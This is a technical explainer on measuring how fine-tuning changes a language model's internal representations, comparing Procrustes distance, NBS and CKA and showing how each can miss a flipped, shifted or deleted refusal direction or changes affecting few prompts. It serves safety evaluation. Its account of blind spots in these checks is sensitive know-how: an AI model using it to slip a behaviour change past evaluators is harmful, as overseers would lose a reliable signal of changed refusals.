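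- The matrix through which each block reads the stream becomes QᵀW_in.
- The matrix through which each block writes to the stream becomes W_out Q.
- The output head becomes QᵀW_head.

The residual stream is now XQ instead of X. Each block computes XQQᵀW_in = XW_in, the same values as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rotation Q therefore never reaches the nonlinear step inside a block. The input matrix cancels Q before that step, and the output matrix reapplies it afterwards.

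The remaining step to check is the normalization between blocks. RMSNorm, the kind used in Llama models, divides each vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. It usually also multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. This gain depends on the axes, but one can fold it into the next weight matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

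One compression method rotates the residual stream onto its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and then deletes the weakest ones. The rotation alone can make the raw distance from the original very large while leaving the outputs identical. After the deletion, the two activation matrices have different widths, so the raw distance can't be computed. An evaluator who receives a tuned model compressed this way has to align its activations with the original's to compare them.

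Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact rotation of the residual stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, stresses that every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream must rotate together, because residual connections carry each token's embedding into every later layer. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters often leaves the embedding matrix frozen. If the embeddings span the space, the only rotation Q that leaves them all unchanged is the identity, so the stream cannot undergo any other exact rotation.

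Even when training updates every weight, it is unlikely to rotate the residual stream. Rotated copies of the model all have the same loss, so the gradient has no component in the direction of rotation, and plain gradient descent would not move the base model that way.

### Axes that training makes special

Kornblith and colleagues argued for ignoring rotations partly because of how networks train. In a linear network, rotating the inputs does not affect how gradient descent learns. And if the starting weights favour no direction, training with a fixed rotation of the activations gives the same range of outcomes as training without one. Neither premise holds for fine-tuning a language model, which starts from trained weights and usually uses Adam rather than plain gradient descent.

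Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0). If the gradient is rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step is (1, 1), which is longer than the first step and so is not a rotation of it.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found these effects in a trained 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions sometimes took extreme values. If no axis were special, the entries of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is higher when extreme values are more common. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating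 the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3.

They then rotated the trained model's weights as described above, and the test loss barely changed from about 3.02. Removing the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm did not remove the extreme values, and further experiments gave strong evidence against rounding error as the cause. This left Adam as the main candidate. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In it, a 12-million-parameter model trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam had no special axes.

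Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the mechanism more directly by training copies of a transformer that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention were 56% apart. Adam also separated equivalent low-rank adapters at the first step. It keeps copies equivalent if they differ only in the order or signs of their dimensions. These rotations are inside heads and adapters rather than in the residual stream, but the cause is the same entry-by-entry squaring.

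Elhage and colleagues also trained a model in which every read from or write to the residual stream went through its own random rotation, and it performed as well as the ordinary model. Special axes therefore seem to be a by-product of training rather than something a transformer needs. Finding them in a model shows that its axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a rotation would harm the model's behaviour.

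The better reason to count a rotation as a change is that fine-tuning starts with the base model's later layers in place. A rotation alters the computation unless those layers adjust to compensate. If they do, the rotation is harmless, but training still caused it, and an evaluator would want to know about it.

### Reporting the alignment matrix

An evaluator can keep this information, because computing the distance also gives the alignment matrix Q. In the flipped example, Q is diagonal with entries −1 and 1, and the −1 represents the reversal that the distance leaves out.

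For a real layer, Q has millions of entries, but one number can summarize its effect on each direction of interest. Let r be the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Since X is close to YQ, the base model's scores Xr are close to Y(Qr), so the tuned model's counterpart of r is Qr. The cosine between r and Qr is rᵀQr, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged, 0 if it became perpendicular to r, and −1 if it reversed, as it does here.

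A single number for the whole rotation Q, such as ‖Q − I‖, is misleading because the data determine only part of Q. A thousand centred prompts span at most 999 of 4,096 dimensions, and the software fills in the rest of Q arbitrarily. A refusal direction r computed from the same prompts lies within the part that the data generally determine, but even there Q is unreliable for directions with very little variance. Fitting Q separately on two halves of the prompts would show whether rᵀQr is stable.

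The simplest addition to a report is the raw cosine of the centred matrices, printed beside NBS. In the example, the raw cosine is 0.6 and NBS is 1. A gap between them means that the orthogonal alignment used to compute NBS removed a difference between the representations. Researchers have published measurements of this gap for fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

### A constant shift

Adding the same vector to every activation moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. If tuning subtracts 2 along the refusal axis in the four-prompt example, instead of flipping the axis, harmful prompts move to −1 and harmless ones to −3. All four are then below the threshold, so a fixed readout refuses none of them. Centring subtracts the tuned average of −2, which makes the two matrices identical and the distance zero. Here Q doesn't reveal the shift either, because centring removes it before alignment.

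Arditi and colleagues made a chat model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga by adding a refusal direction at one layer, which is a shift of this kind. Both measures would miss the shift at that layer. Later layers would turn it into changes that vary from prompt to prompt, which the measures could detect.

Fine-tuning can learn such shifts. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing its bias, the constant term that many layers already have. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only added vectors of this kind, leaving the original weights frozen. For nearly all pairs of model and dataset, this improved scores on mathematics tests about as much as training the whole model. The result concerns reasoning rather than safety, but it shows how much a constant shift can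 change a model's behaviour.

Ordinary adapters may also shift activations by a nearly constant vector, which centring would remove. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that trained low-rank adapters add to a model on 20 tokens of training data and 20 tokens about the battle of Trafalgar. For several tasks, almost all the added vectors lay along a single line. They could still differ in size and sign between tokens, and centring removes only their average. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the models also depended to some extent on their average shift, since removing it made them worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

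*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift in the model's activations to measure which safety examples are worth mixing into ordinary fine-tuning data. It scores each example by how much more the reference answer resembles a refusal, in those activations, than the answer the model would have given. Examples score highly if the model would have complied and the reference answer refuses.

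The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. The tuned models gave unsafe answers to an average of 59.23% of harmful requests when the safety examples were chosen at random from the BeaverTails dataset, and 13.70% when they were selected by this score.

Zhang and colleagues tuned three chat models on either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples. They ran harmful prompts through each model before and after tuning, projected the activations onto two principal components and measured the distance between the centres of the two sets. The highest-scoring examples generally moved the centre further, which is not very surprising because the score already measures a gap in activations. Centring each matrix puts both centres at zero, so on centred data this measure of drift would be zero for every model.

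The choice of prompts also affects whether the measures detect a change. Suppose tuning moves the harmful prompts from +1 to −1 on the refusal axis and leaves the harmless ones at −1. On the two harmful prompts alone, this is a constant shift, so the Procrustes distance is zero. On all four prompts, the refusal axis no longer has any variation, and NBS falls to 0.89. Safety evaluations may naturally use only harmful requests, but these measures would then miss the most important change, which is that the refusal axis no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

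Centring removes the average shift between the two models' representations, but an evaluator can report that shift separately with little extra computation, along with how much of it lies along the refusal direction. For N prompts, the squared raw distance before centring equals the squared raw distance after centring plus N times the squared length of the average shift.

### Scale and what normalization cancels

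Doubling every activation changes the unnormalized Procrustes distance but not the angular shape distance, NBS or CKA. Ignoring this change of scale is safe at the end of the network. The final RMSNorm divides each vector by its length just before the output head, so the head receives the same input whether or not the residual stream has doubled.

Scaling up the residual stream in the middle of a Llama-type model reduces the relative effect of every later block, unless those blocks' outputs grow as well. This is because normalization applies only to the copy of the stream that a block reads, and the block adds its output to the original. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and the next block adds (0, 1), giving (3, 5). If the stream had been (6, 8), the block would have read the same normalized vector and added the same (0, 1), giving (6, 9). The second entry is then 1.5 times the first, instead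 of 1.67 times.

The measures can also register a change that does not affect the model's output. They cancel only a single scale for the whole matrix, so if tuning doubled the activations of the two harmful prompts in the example and changed nothing else, NBS would fall to 0.96. At the last layer, the output scores would still be identical, because the final RMSNorm cancels the scale of each prompt separately.

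Normalization does not cancel the learned gains or LayerNorm's learned offset. Changing a gain during fine-tuning alters how the next block processes the stream, but not the activations recorded just before the gain is applied. No distance computed on those activations can detect the change, with or without alignment. The evaluator has to examine the weights or a later layer.

### Deleting a direction

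The measures can also miss a change that they do not deliberately ignore, simply because it is small. Suppose that tuning deletes one principal component holding a share p of the variance and leaves the rest alone. Then

NBS = √(1 − p)

CKA = √(1 − p²D)

where D is the effective dimension, (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) for the eigenvalues λ of the base model's kernel matrix. It is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. For a component with 1% of the variance and an effective dimension of 20, NBS is 0.995 and CKA is 0.999. The normalized Procrustes distance is 0.10, and the angle is 5.7 degrees.

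The distance of 0.10 and the similarity of 0.995 describe the same deletion, but the distance makes the change look larger. Procrustes distance seems sensitive partly because of its scale, since near perfect similarity it grows with the square root of the change. But the difference from CKA is real. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, replaced one component at a time with noise of equal variance in five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains. NBS fell in proportion to the component's variance, and CKA fell in proportion to the square of that variance. For a component with 1% of the variance, their formulas give an NBS of about 0.99 and a CKA of about 0.998.

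CKA misses the removal of small components, but it is more sensitive than the Procrustes similarity score to the removal of a dominant one. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data in which the largest component holds about 60% of the variance. Deleting that component lowers CKA to 0.273 and the Procrustes score to 0.389.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much damage such insensitivity can hide. They deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest, and refitted a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. They counted the damage as detected once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected it only after 97% of the components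 were deleted, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

A third measure, based on canonical correlations, needed only about 55%. But it also rated the seventh layers of two models with different random seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model, so it partly detects differences caused only by the seed. Procrustes distance was the best compromise of the three, but it still missed a ten-point loss of accuracy.

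The distance between models trained from different seeds is too lenient a baseline for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because those two start out identical. A fairer baseline might be the distance between two tuned versions that differ only in the random order of their training data. A distance of 0.10 could be clearly larger than that.

Deleting the refusal direction gives exactly the same NBS and CKA as deleting an unused direction with the same variance, because the formulas depend only on variance. Distinguishing the two deletions requires a method that tracks a specified direction.

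### A few changed prompts

The measures can also miss a change because it affects few prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts and the activations change on only 20 of them, each by a vector with a quarter of the activation's squared length. If those 20 activations have average squared length, the squared change is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 of the total. Alignment can only reduce the distance, so the normalized Procrustes distance over all 1,000 prompts is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. On the 20 prompts alone, it could be as high as about 0.5.

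Safety training is likely to produce this pattern, because it aims to change the answers to some requests and leave the rest alone. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measures how far refusal training moved a model's last-token activations on benign instructions and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The distances are raw and uncentred, so they include any average shift. Training low-rank adapters moved the activations less than training every weight did on benign instructions, but more on jailbreaks. An evaluator's conclusion about which method changed the model more could therefore depend on which prompts they tested.

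## Whether a small distance means the same behaviour

Later layers work largely by taking weighted sums of activations. If two activation matrices nearly coincide after alignment, nearly the same weighted sums are available in both models, which should limit how differently the models can behave. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) made this argument exact in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Their theorem is the best theoretical reason to trust a small Procrustes distance. But it concerns an average over many tasks, with readouts refitted for each model, so it doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on refusal, which is a single task and may depend on weights that fine-tuning left unchanged.

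### The best readout for a target

A target z is a list with one number per prompt, the answer that a readout ought to give. For refusal, z could be +1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. A readout with weights w gives the answers Xw, where X is centred as before. Harvey and colleagues define the best weights as those that maximize

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

where M is the number of prompts. The first term rewards answers that agree with the target. The second is a penalty, with G(X) = aC_X + bI, where C_X = XᵀX/M is the covariance of the activations and I is the identity matrix. The constant a penalizes large answers and b penalizes large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

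w* = (1/M) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz

With a = 1 and a positive b, this is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With a = 0, w* is proportional to Xᵀz. If half the prompts are harmful, Xᵀz points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Arditi and colleagues compute a refusal direction this way, so a = 0 is a natural case for studying refusal.

The answers from the best readout are Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = (1/M) X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ. With a = 0 and b equal to the trace of C_X, this K_X is the ordinary kernel matrix divided by its trace. Let K_X and K_Y stand for these scaled kernel matrices from here on. If v* holds the best weights for the tuned model, the agreement between the two models on the target is

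⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = zᵀK_X K_Y z

### CKA as an average over targets

Harvey and colleagues then average over random targets. They assume that a target's values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between prompts, or E[zzᵀ] = I, as if someone tossed a coin for each prompt to decide its label. The average agreement is then Tr(K_X K_Y). Dividing it by the square root of the product of each model's average agreement with itself gives exactly CKA. The average squared difference between the two sets of answers also has a simple form:

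E‖Xw* − Yv*‖² = ‖K_X − K_Y‖²

Other penalties give other measures. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives a similarity based on canonical correlations, and ridge regression gives a distance called GULP.

CKA's neglect of small components can be understood through the readout. When a = 0, the readout multiplies a target that lies along a principal component by that component's share of the variance, so the output is small when the component is small.

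The questions an evaluator wants to answer, such as whether a prompt is harmful or about chemistry, tend to have similar answers for similar prompts, unlike labels assigned by coin toss. Harvey and colleagues give a general formula, Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), in which K_z = E[zzᵀ] describes whichever distribution of targets the evaluator cares about.

### How Procrustes distance bounds the readouts

Let P be the normalized Procrustes distance. For kernel matrices with a trace of 1, the theorem is

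P⁴/R ≤ E‖Xw* − Yv*‖² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

Here R is the participation ratio of the difference K_X − K_Y. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that difference,

R = (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

R is the effective dimension of the difference between the kernels, which is roughly the number of directions over which the change spreads. Both kernels have trace 1, so the eigenvalues of their difference sum to zero, and R must be at least 2.

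The proof uses two facts from quantum information theory to bound the nuclear norm of K_X − K_Y. Uhlmann's theorem implies that the norm is at most √(4 − 4F²), where F is the fidelity, and the Powers–Størmer inequality implies that it is at least P². Dividing the squared nuclear norm by R gives the squared difference in the theorem.

Harvey and colleagues state the bounds for any traces α and β, with 2(α + β) in place of the 4. They also allow any penalty of the form above, but P then compares the reweighted matrices X G(X)^(−½) and Y G(Y)^(−½), scaled by 1/√M, instead of the activations. The theorem applies to an ordinary Procrustes distance only when a = 0.

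If P is 0.10, the average squared difference between answers is at most 0.020 when R is 2 and at most 0.0004 when R is 100. A single model's answers have an average squared length of 1/D, where D is the effective dimension of its activations. If D is 20, this is 0.05, and a difference of 0.020 would be large by comparison. But the bound is tight only when both kernel matrices have rank 1, and those of real models are far from rank 1.

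The converse holds only when R is small. Rearranging the left side gives P² ≤ √(R · E‖Xw* − Yv*‖²). If the average squared difference is 0.0001, P is at most 0.12 when R is 2 but could be as high as 0.47 when R is 500. Many small changes spread over hundreds of directions can add up to a large Procrustes distance while barely changing the average readout. A small Procrustes distance is therefore the stronger result, which is a reason to report it instead of CKA.

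These statements are exact for the prompts the evaluator ran, but the distance is only an estimate for other prompts the model might receive. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither squared Procrustes distance nor CKA has an unbiased estimator from limited samples. Corrections can reduce the bias but not remove it, and they often increase the variance. The squared distance between kernel matrices, which equals the average readout difference up to scaling, does have an unbiased estimator. For sampled prompts and neurons, the paper bounds this estimator's error at a rate that doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex. In a language model every neuron is available, so only the prompts are a sample.

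### One target instead of the average

Average agreement over targets can be high even when the one target that matters is lost. If tuning deletes a component, as in the earlier example, agreement on a target along that component is exactly zero, however high CKA is. Computing zᵀK_X K_Y z for the target of interest, z, detects this loss. Dividing the result by the lengths of K_X z and K_Y z gives a cosine, which is easier to interpret.

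Harvey and colleagues also give the best and worst cases. Over all targets of length 1, the highest and lowest possible agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)

The worst-case agreement, given by the smallest eigenvalue, is of limited use because it is never above zero, even when a model is compared with itself. Centring prevents any readout from producing the same non-zero answer for every prompt, so the agreement on a constant target is zero. The largest absolute eigenvalue of K_X − K_Y is a better worst-case number. It is the biggest difference in answers that any target of length 1 can produce, and it is zero for identical models.

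Procrustes distance does constrain individual targets, though not very tightly. Scale z to length 1, and let p = zᵀK_X z be the share of the base model's variance that lies along the target. For the balanced harmful-or-harmless target, p is the share that comes from the gap between the two group averages. Let q be the same share in the tuned model. Now split each scaled activation matrix into the part along z and everything else. Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the inner product of the two matrices after alignment, and neither part can contribute more than the product of its lengths in the two models, so

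NBS ≤ √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

In terms of the angular shape distance θ, this means that arcsin √p and arcsin √q differ by at most θ. A normalized Procrustes distance of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees, which gives these limits:

| Harmful–harmless gap, share of base model's variance | Smallest possible share in tuned model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | practically 0 |

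So the same distance can be reassuring or uninformative, depending on how prominent the distinction was in the base model. An evaluator can compute p from the base model alone, and should probably do so before deciding what counts as a small distance.

### Weights that stay where they are

These results allow each model its own best readout, so they cannot rule out a change like the flipped refusal axis. The theorem guarantees that the information is still available, but a guarantee for the model's own fixed weights has to be based on the raw distance.

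Two theoretical papers appear to contradict each other on whether a small distance means the same behaviour, mostly because they treat refitting differently. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They test functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small map from one network's layer into another's and running the second network's remaining layers on the result. If a rotation maps one representation exactly onto the other, the stitched network can do any task that the second network could. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because two networks can solve the same task while keeping different irrelevant details about the input.

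Almudévar and Ortega tested whether layers with similar representations also function alike, using 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted a pair as functionally similar if stitching the two layers together with a trained map kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As the similarity of the representations approached 1, the probability that a pair was functionally similar also approached 1. This held even when they restricted the maps to approximate rotations, the case closest to Procrustes. Many pairs with low similarity were functionally similar too. They tested no transformers, and because the map is trained for each pair, it can undo a rotation that would break the original network, so the pair would still pass.

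Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) conclude more pessimistically, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, that a network's representation and its function can each change while the other stays the same. They study networks with two linear layers, where the hidden representation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Changing W₂ alone changes the function but not the representation. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the representation without changing the output. With enough spare dimensions, the hidden representation can take almost any form. In one example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arrange the items in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy.

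The first half of that result applies directly to a tuned model. If safety training changed only the layers after the one being compared, the distance at that layer would be zero, but the model's behaviour could be completely different. An evaluator can compare several layers to catch such changes, but this would still miss a change to the output head, which comes after all of them.

Arbitrary representations are less of a concern in practice. Braun and colleagues found that networks whose outputs withstand noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent inputs, and that their representations must reflect the task. In the most constrained solutions they analyse, the training data determine the representation up to rotation and reflection, which Procrustes distance ignores. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor low error on new data imposes this limit. These results don't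 establish that a fine-tuned language model is constrained in this way, because the exact results are for linear networks and the nonlinear ones come from simulations.

### Do distances track behaviour in trained networks?

The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* found little work on how representational and functional similarity relate. The tests it describes favour different measures. Procrustes did better than CKA in one, both beat canonical correlations in another, and GULP beat CKA and canonical correlations in a third.

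The first of these is by Ding and colleagues, whose deletion experiment on BERT appeared earlier. In a broader benchmark, they took the most accurate representation in each group as a reference, then measured every other representation's distance from it and the gap in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps do. The table gives rank correlations for the language models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

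| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Canonical correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Refitted sentiment readout | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Refitted sentiment readout | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
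| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance always scores close to the best measure, and it narrowly has the highest average across the language tests, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA. On image classifiers the two scored almost the same, and neither predicted accuracy on corrupted images, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.04.

The row for fine-tuning seeds is the most relevant to safety. Its 100 models all started from the same pretrained BERT and learned the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary pairs, yet the distances predicted some of the differences in accuracy on the misleading ones.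 This gives some hope of detecting a change without having the prompts that trigger it.

The last two rows are much less encouraging. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little, or that variation from two kinds of seed is harder to separate. The measures performed close to chance on the numerical test, and a safety evaluator usually cares about unusual inputs such as jailbreaks. Ding and colleagues also compared sibling models with each other, not a base model with its tuned version.

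### Large distances without much change in behaviour

Even if a small distance reliably indicated the same behaviour, a large one might not indicate different behaviour. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving some points in a set of activations far in one direction, while leaving the rest in place, makes CKA between the original and altered sets fall towards a limit that is usually low. Moving a single point far enough is sufficient.

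CKA scores can change greatly while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. In one experiment, researchers took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 training pictures and moved a subset of them in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to about 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled over 90% of each set correctly. In a second experiment, they retrained a network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. The grid of CKA scores came to resemble pictures such as a Christmas tree and a goblin, while accuracy went from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%.

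Davari and colleagues tested only CKA, and they recommend reporting Procrustes distance, among other measures, alongside it. But Procrustes distance has the same weakness. As the moved points get further away, the split between moved and unmoved points dominates the kernel matrix. If that split accounted for a share p of the variance before the move, NBS tends to √p and CKA tends to p√D, where D is the effective dimension as before. When p is 5% and D is 20, both limits are 0.22.

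A safety-tuned model could plausibly do something similar. Suppose that training pushes harmful prompts the model already refused much further past the refusal threshold. The distance may be large even though every decision stays the same. The wider margin might make refusals harder to undo, but an evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the model had changed which requests it refuses.

### Similar drift, different damage

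Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, tested more directly whether the amount of drift predicts the damage. Tonmoy trained rank-4 adapters on E5, a text encoder that turns a passage into a single vector so that a search engine can find passages close to a query. The adapters were trained with two objectives. The contrastive objective pulls each query towards its matching passage, which is close to how E5 was originally trained. The other, masked-language modelling, trains the model to predict hidden words. Tonmoy also tried training every weight, adding random noise to the weights, and using random adapters of the same size as the trained ones.

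The changes in search quality are in percentage points, on web queries (MS MARCO) and medical ones (NFCorpus).

| Change to E5 | CKA with original | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adapters | 0.9998 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, adapters | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, every weight | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia text | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
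| Hidden words, MS MARCO text | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Tonmoy's main comparison is between contrastive and hidden-word training on the same MS MARCO passages. A CKA of 0.88 went with a loss of about 2 points on web search, and a CKA of 0.81 with a loss of about 10. Tonmoy treats the two amounts of drift as roughly equal despite their very different effects, and concludes that such measures can detect change but cannot show how it affects performance.

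The two CKA scores match only loosely, and with medical passages as the comparison inputs they barely match, at 0.908 and 0.738. But the table supports CKA more than that conclusion suggests. On web search, CKA puts the six versions in almost the right order, with only the noise row and the contrastive adapters swapped, though its scores don't reflect the size of the damage. The medical column gives better evidence against CKA. Random noise reduced CKA to 0.880 and lowered performance by 6.6 points, while contrastive training of every weight reduced CKA further, to 0.854, but lowered performance by only 1.6 points.

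A second experiment used BERT. Tonmoy measured drift by neighbourhood overlap, the average share of a text's ten nearest neighbours that stay the same after training. More training on BERT's original task, predicting hidden words, left the overlap at 0.84 and improved medical search by 1.2 points. Contrastive training reduced the overlap to 0.32 and improved medical search by 16.0 points, so the larger drift accompanied the larger gain. Tonmoy had planned to compare equal amounts of drift and had set a target range of 0.28 to 0.36 in advance. Because the hidden-word model missed that range, the experiment shows only that more drift need not mean more harm.

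By definition, the distance from the base model to the tuned model equals the distance from the tuned model to the base, so training that adds refusals and training that removes them can produce the same number. Finding out which happened requires checking the model's behaviour.

Tonmoy did not test Procrustes distance. Both models are also encoders that produce vectors, not chat models that answer or refuse. Procrustes might have distinguished some cases that CKA did not, since it gives more weight to small components than CKA does. But there is no reason to think it would have shown whether a change was an improvement.

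Fitting a readout for the one target of interest avoids much of this difficulty, but it needs more care than people usually take. Tonmoy fitted two readouts to the same E5 vectors to sort banking questions by topic. The first, fitted on 2,000 examples with a fixed weight penalty, reached 63.5% accuracy. The second, fitted on all 10,000 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, reached 92.1%. During contrastive training, the weaker readout improved to about 78%, while the stronger one stayed near 93%. An evaluator with only the weaker readout would have wrongly reported a large improvement in the representation.

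## Scale, shape and output head in quantized and fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models

Every language model has a built-in readout, the output head, which nobody refits before using it. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses the head to calculate how much a model's loss can change when its last-layer activations drift. Lin and Sun tested this calculation on variants of Llama, Qwen and other models with about 8 billion parameters. Some variants came from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and others came from fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, but none came from safety training.

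### Splitting the difference into scale and shape

In this section, X and Y hold the activations that enter the output head, with one row per token and no centring. Let n be the number of rows, and let ρ_X = ‖X‖/√n be the root-mean-square length of the rows of X. For any orthogonal matrix Q, let

Ω = Tr(XᵀYQ) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between X and YQ. Expanding the square, as in the derivation of the Procrustes distance, gives

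‖X − YQ‖²/n = ρ_X² + ρ_Y² − 2ρ_Xρ_YΩ

This is the law of cosines for a triangle with sides ρ_X and ρ_Y. Adding and subtracting 2ρ_Xρ_Y turns it into

‖X − YQ‖²/n = (ρ_X − ρ_Y)² + 2ρ_Xρ_Y(1 − Ω)

The scale term (ρ_X − ρ_Y)² is zero when the two models' activations have the same typical length. The shape term 2ρ_Xρ_Y(1 − Ω) is zero when YQ is a scaled copy of X. This decomposition is exact for every Q. Without alignment, Q is the identity matrix and Ω is the raw cosine. With the best alignment, Ω is normalized Bures similarity (NBS), except that the activations here are uncentred, as they are for the raw cosine.

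Lin and Sun don't centre the activations, so a constant shift still counts as a difference. For the earlier example of a shift by 2 along the refusal axis, the mean squared difference is 4 instead of zero. Scale accounts for 0.58 of this and shape for 3.42. Ω is 0.745, and no alignment can raise it.

A large component shared by all the activations makes any two matrices look alike, which may be why the similarity Ω differs so much between Llama and Qwen. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 2-bit quantization lowers Ω to 0.775 in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.982 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen's loss nevertheless changes slightly more, so a similarity of 0.98 does not mean the same thing in both models.

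### From activations to loss

The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Let h_j be the column of the output head that produces the score for token j, and let y be the correct token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

p₁(h₁ − h_y) + p₂(h₂ − h_y) + …

with one term for each wrong token. The wrong tokens' probabilities add up to at most 1, so the gradient cannot be longer than K, the largest distance between any two columns of the head. Moving an activation by a distance d therefore changes the loss by at most Kd. For Llama-3.1-8B, K is 2.61. A cruder calculation based on how far the whole head can stretch a vector gives 133.8.

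This covers a variant that kept the base model's head. If the head also changed, Lin and Sun imagine a hybrid that applies the base model's head to the variant's aligned activations. The base model and the hybrid differ only in their activations, and the hybrid and the variant differ only in their heads. Adding the two steps gives the full bound on the average change in loss:

|change in loss| ≤ K√((ρ_X − ρ_Y)² + 2ρ_Xρ_Y(1 − Ω)) + √2 · ‖Σ_Y^½(QH_X − H_Y)‖

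Here H_X and H_Y are the two heads, and Σ_Y is YᵀY/n. The norm in the head term is the root-mean-square difference between the score vectors that the two heads produce from the same activations. A difference between the heads adds nothing to this norm if it lies in a direction in which the variant's activations have no component.

The head term captures changes that a comparison of layers would miss, and it can make up most of the bound. For a 6-bit version of Qwen3-8B-Base on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the feature term (the part with K) is 26.8 and the head term is 77.4. An 8-bit version that kept the original head has a feature term of 42.1 and no head term, so its total is less than half as large even though its activations moved further.

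### With or without alignment

The bound holds for every Q, so an evaluator has to choose one. The earlier example of the flipped refusal axis shows the effect of this choice when the model's head has two tokens, "Sorry" with the column (1, 0) and "Sure" with the column (−1, 0). If "Sorry" is correct for harmful prompts and "Sure" for harmless ones, flipping the axis raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13 on every prompt.

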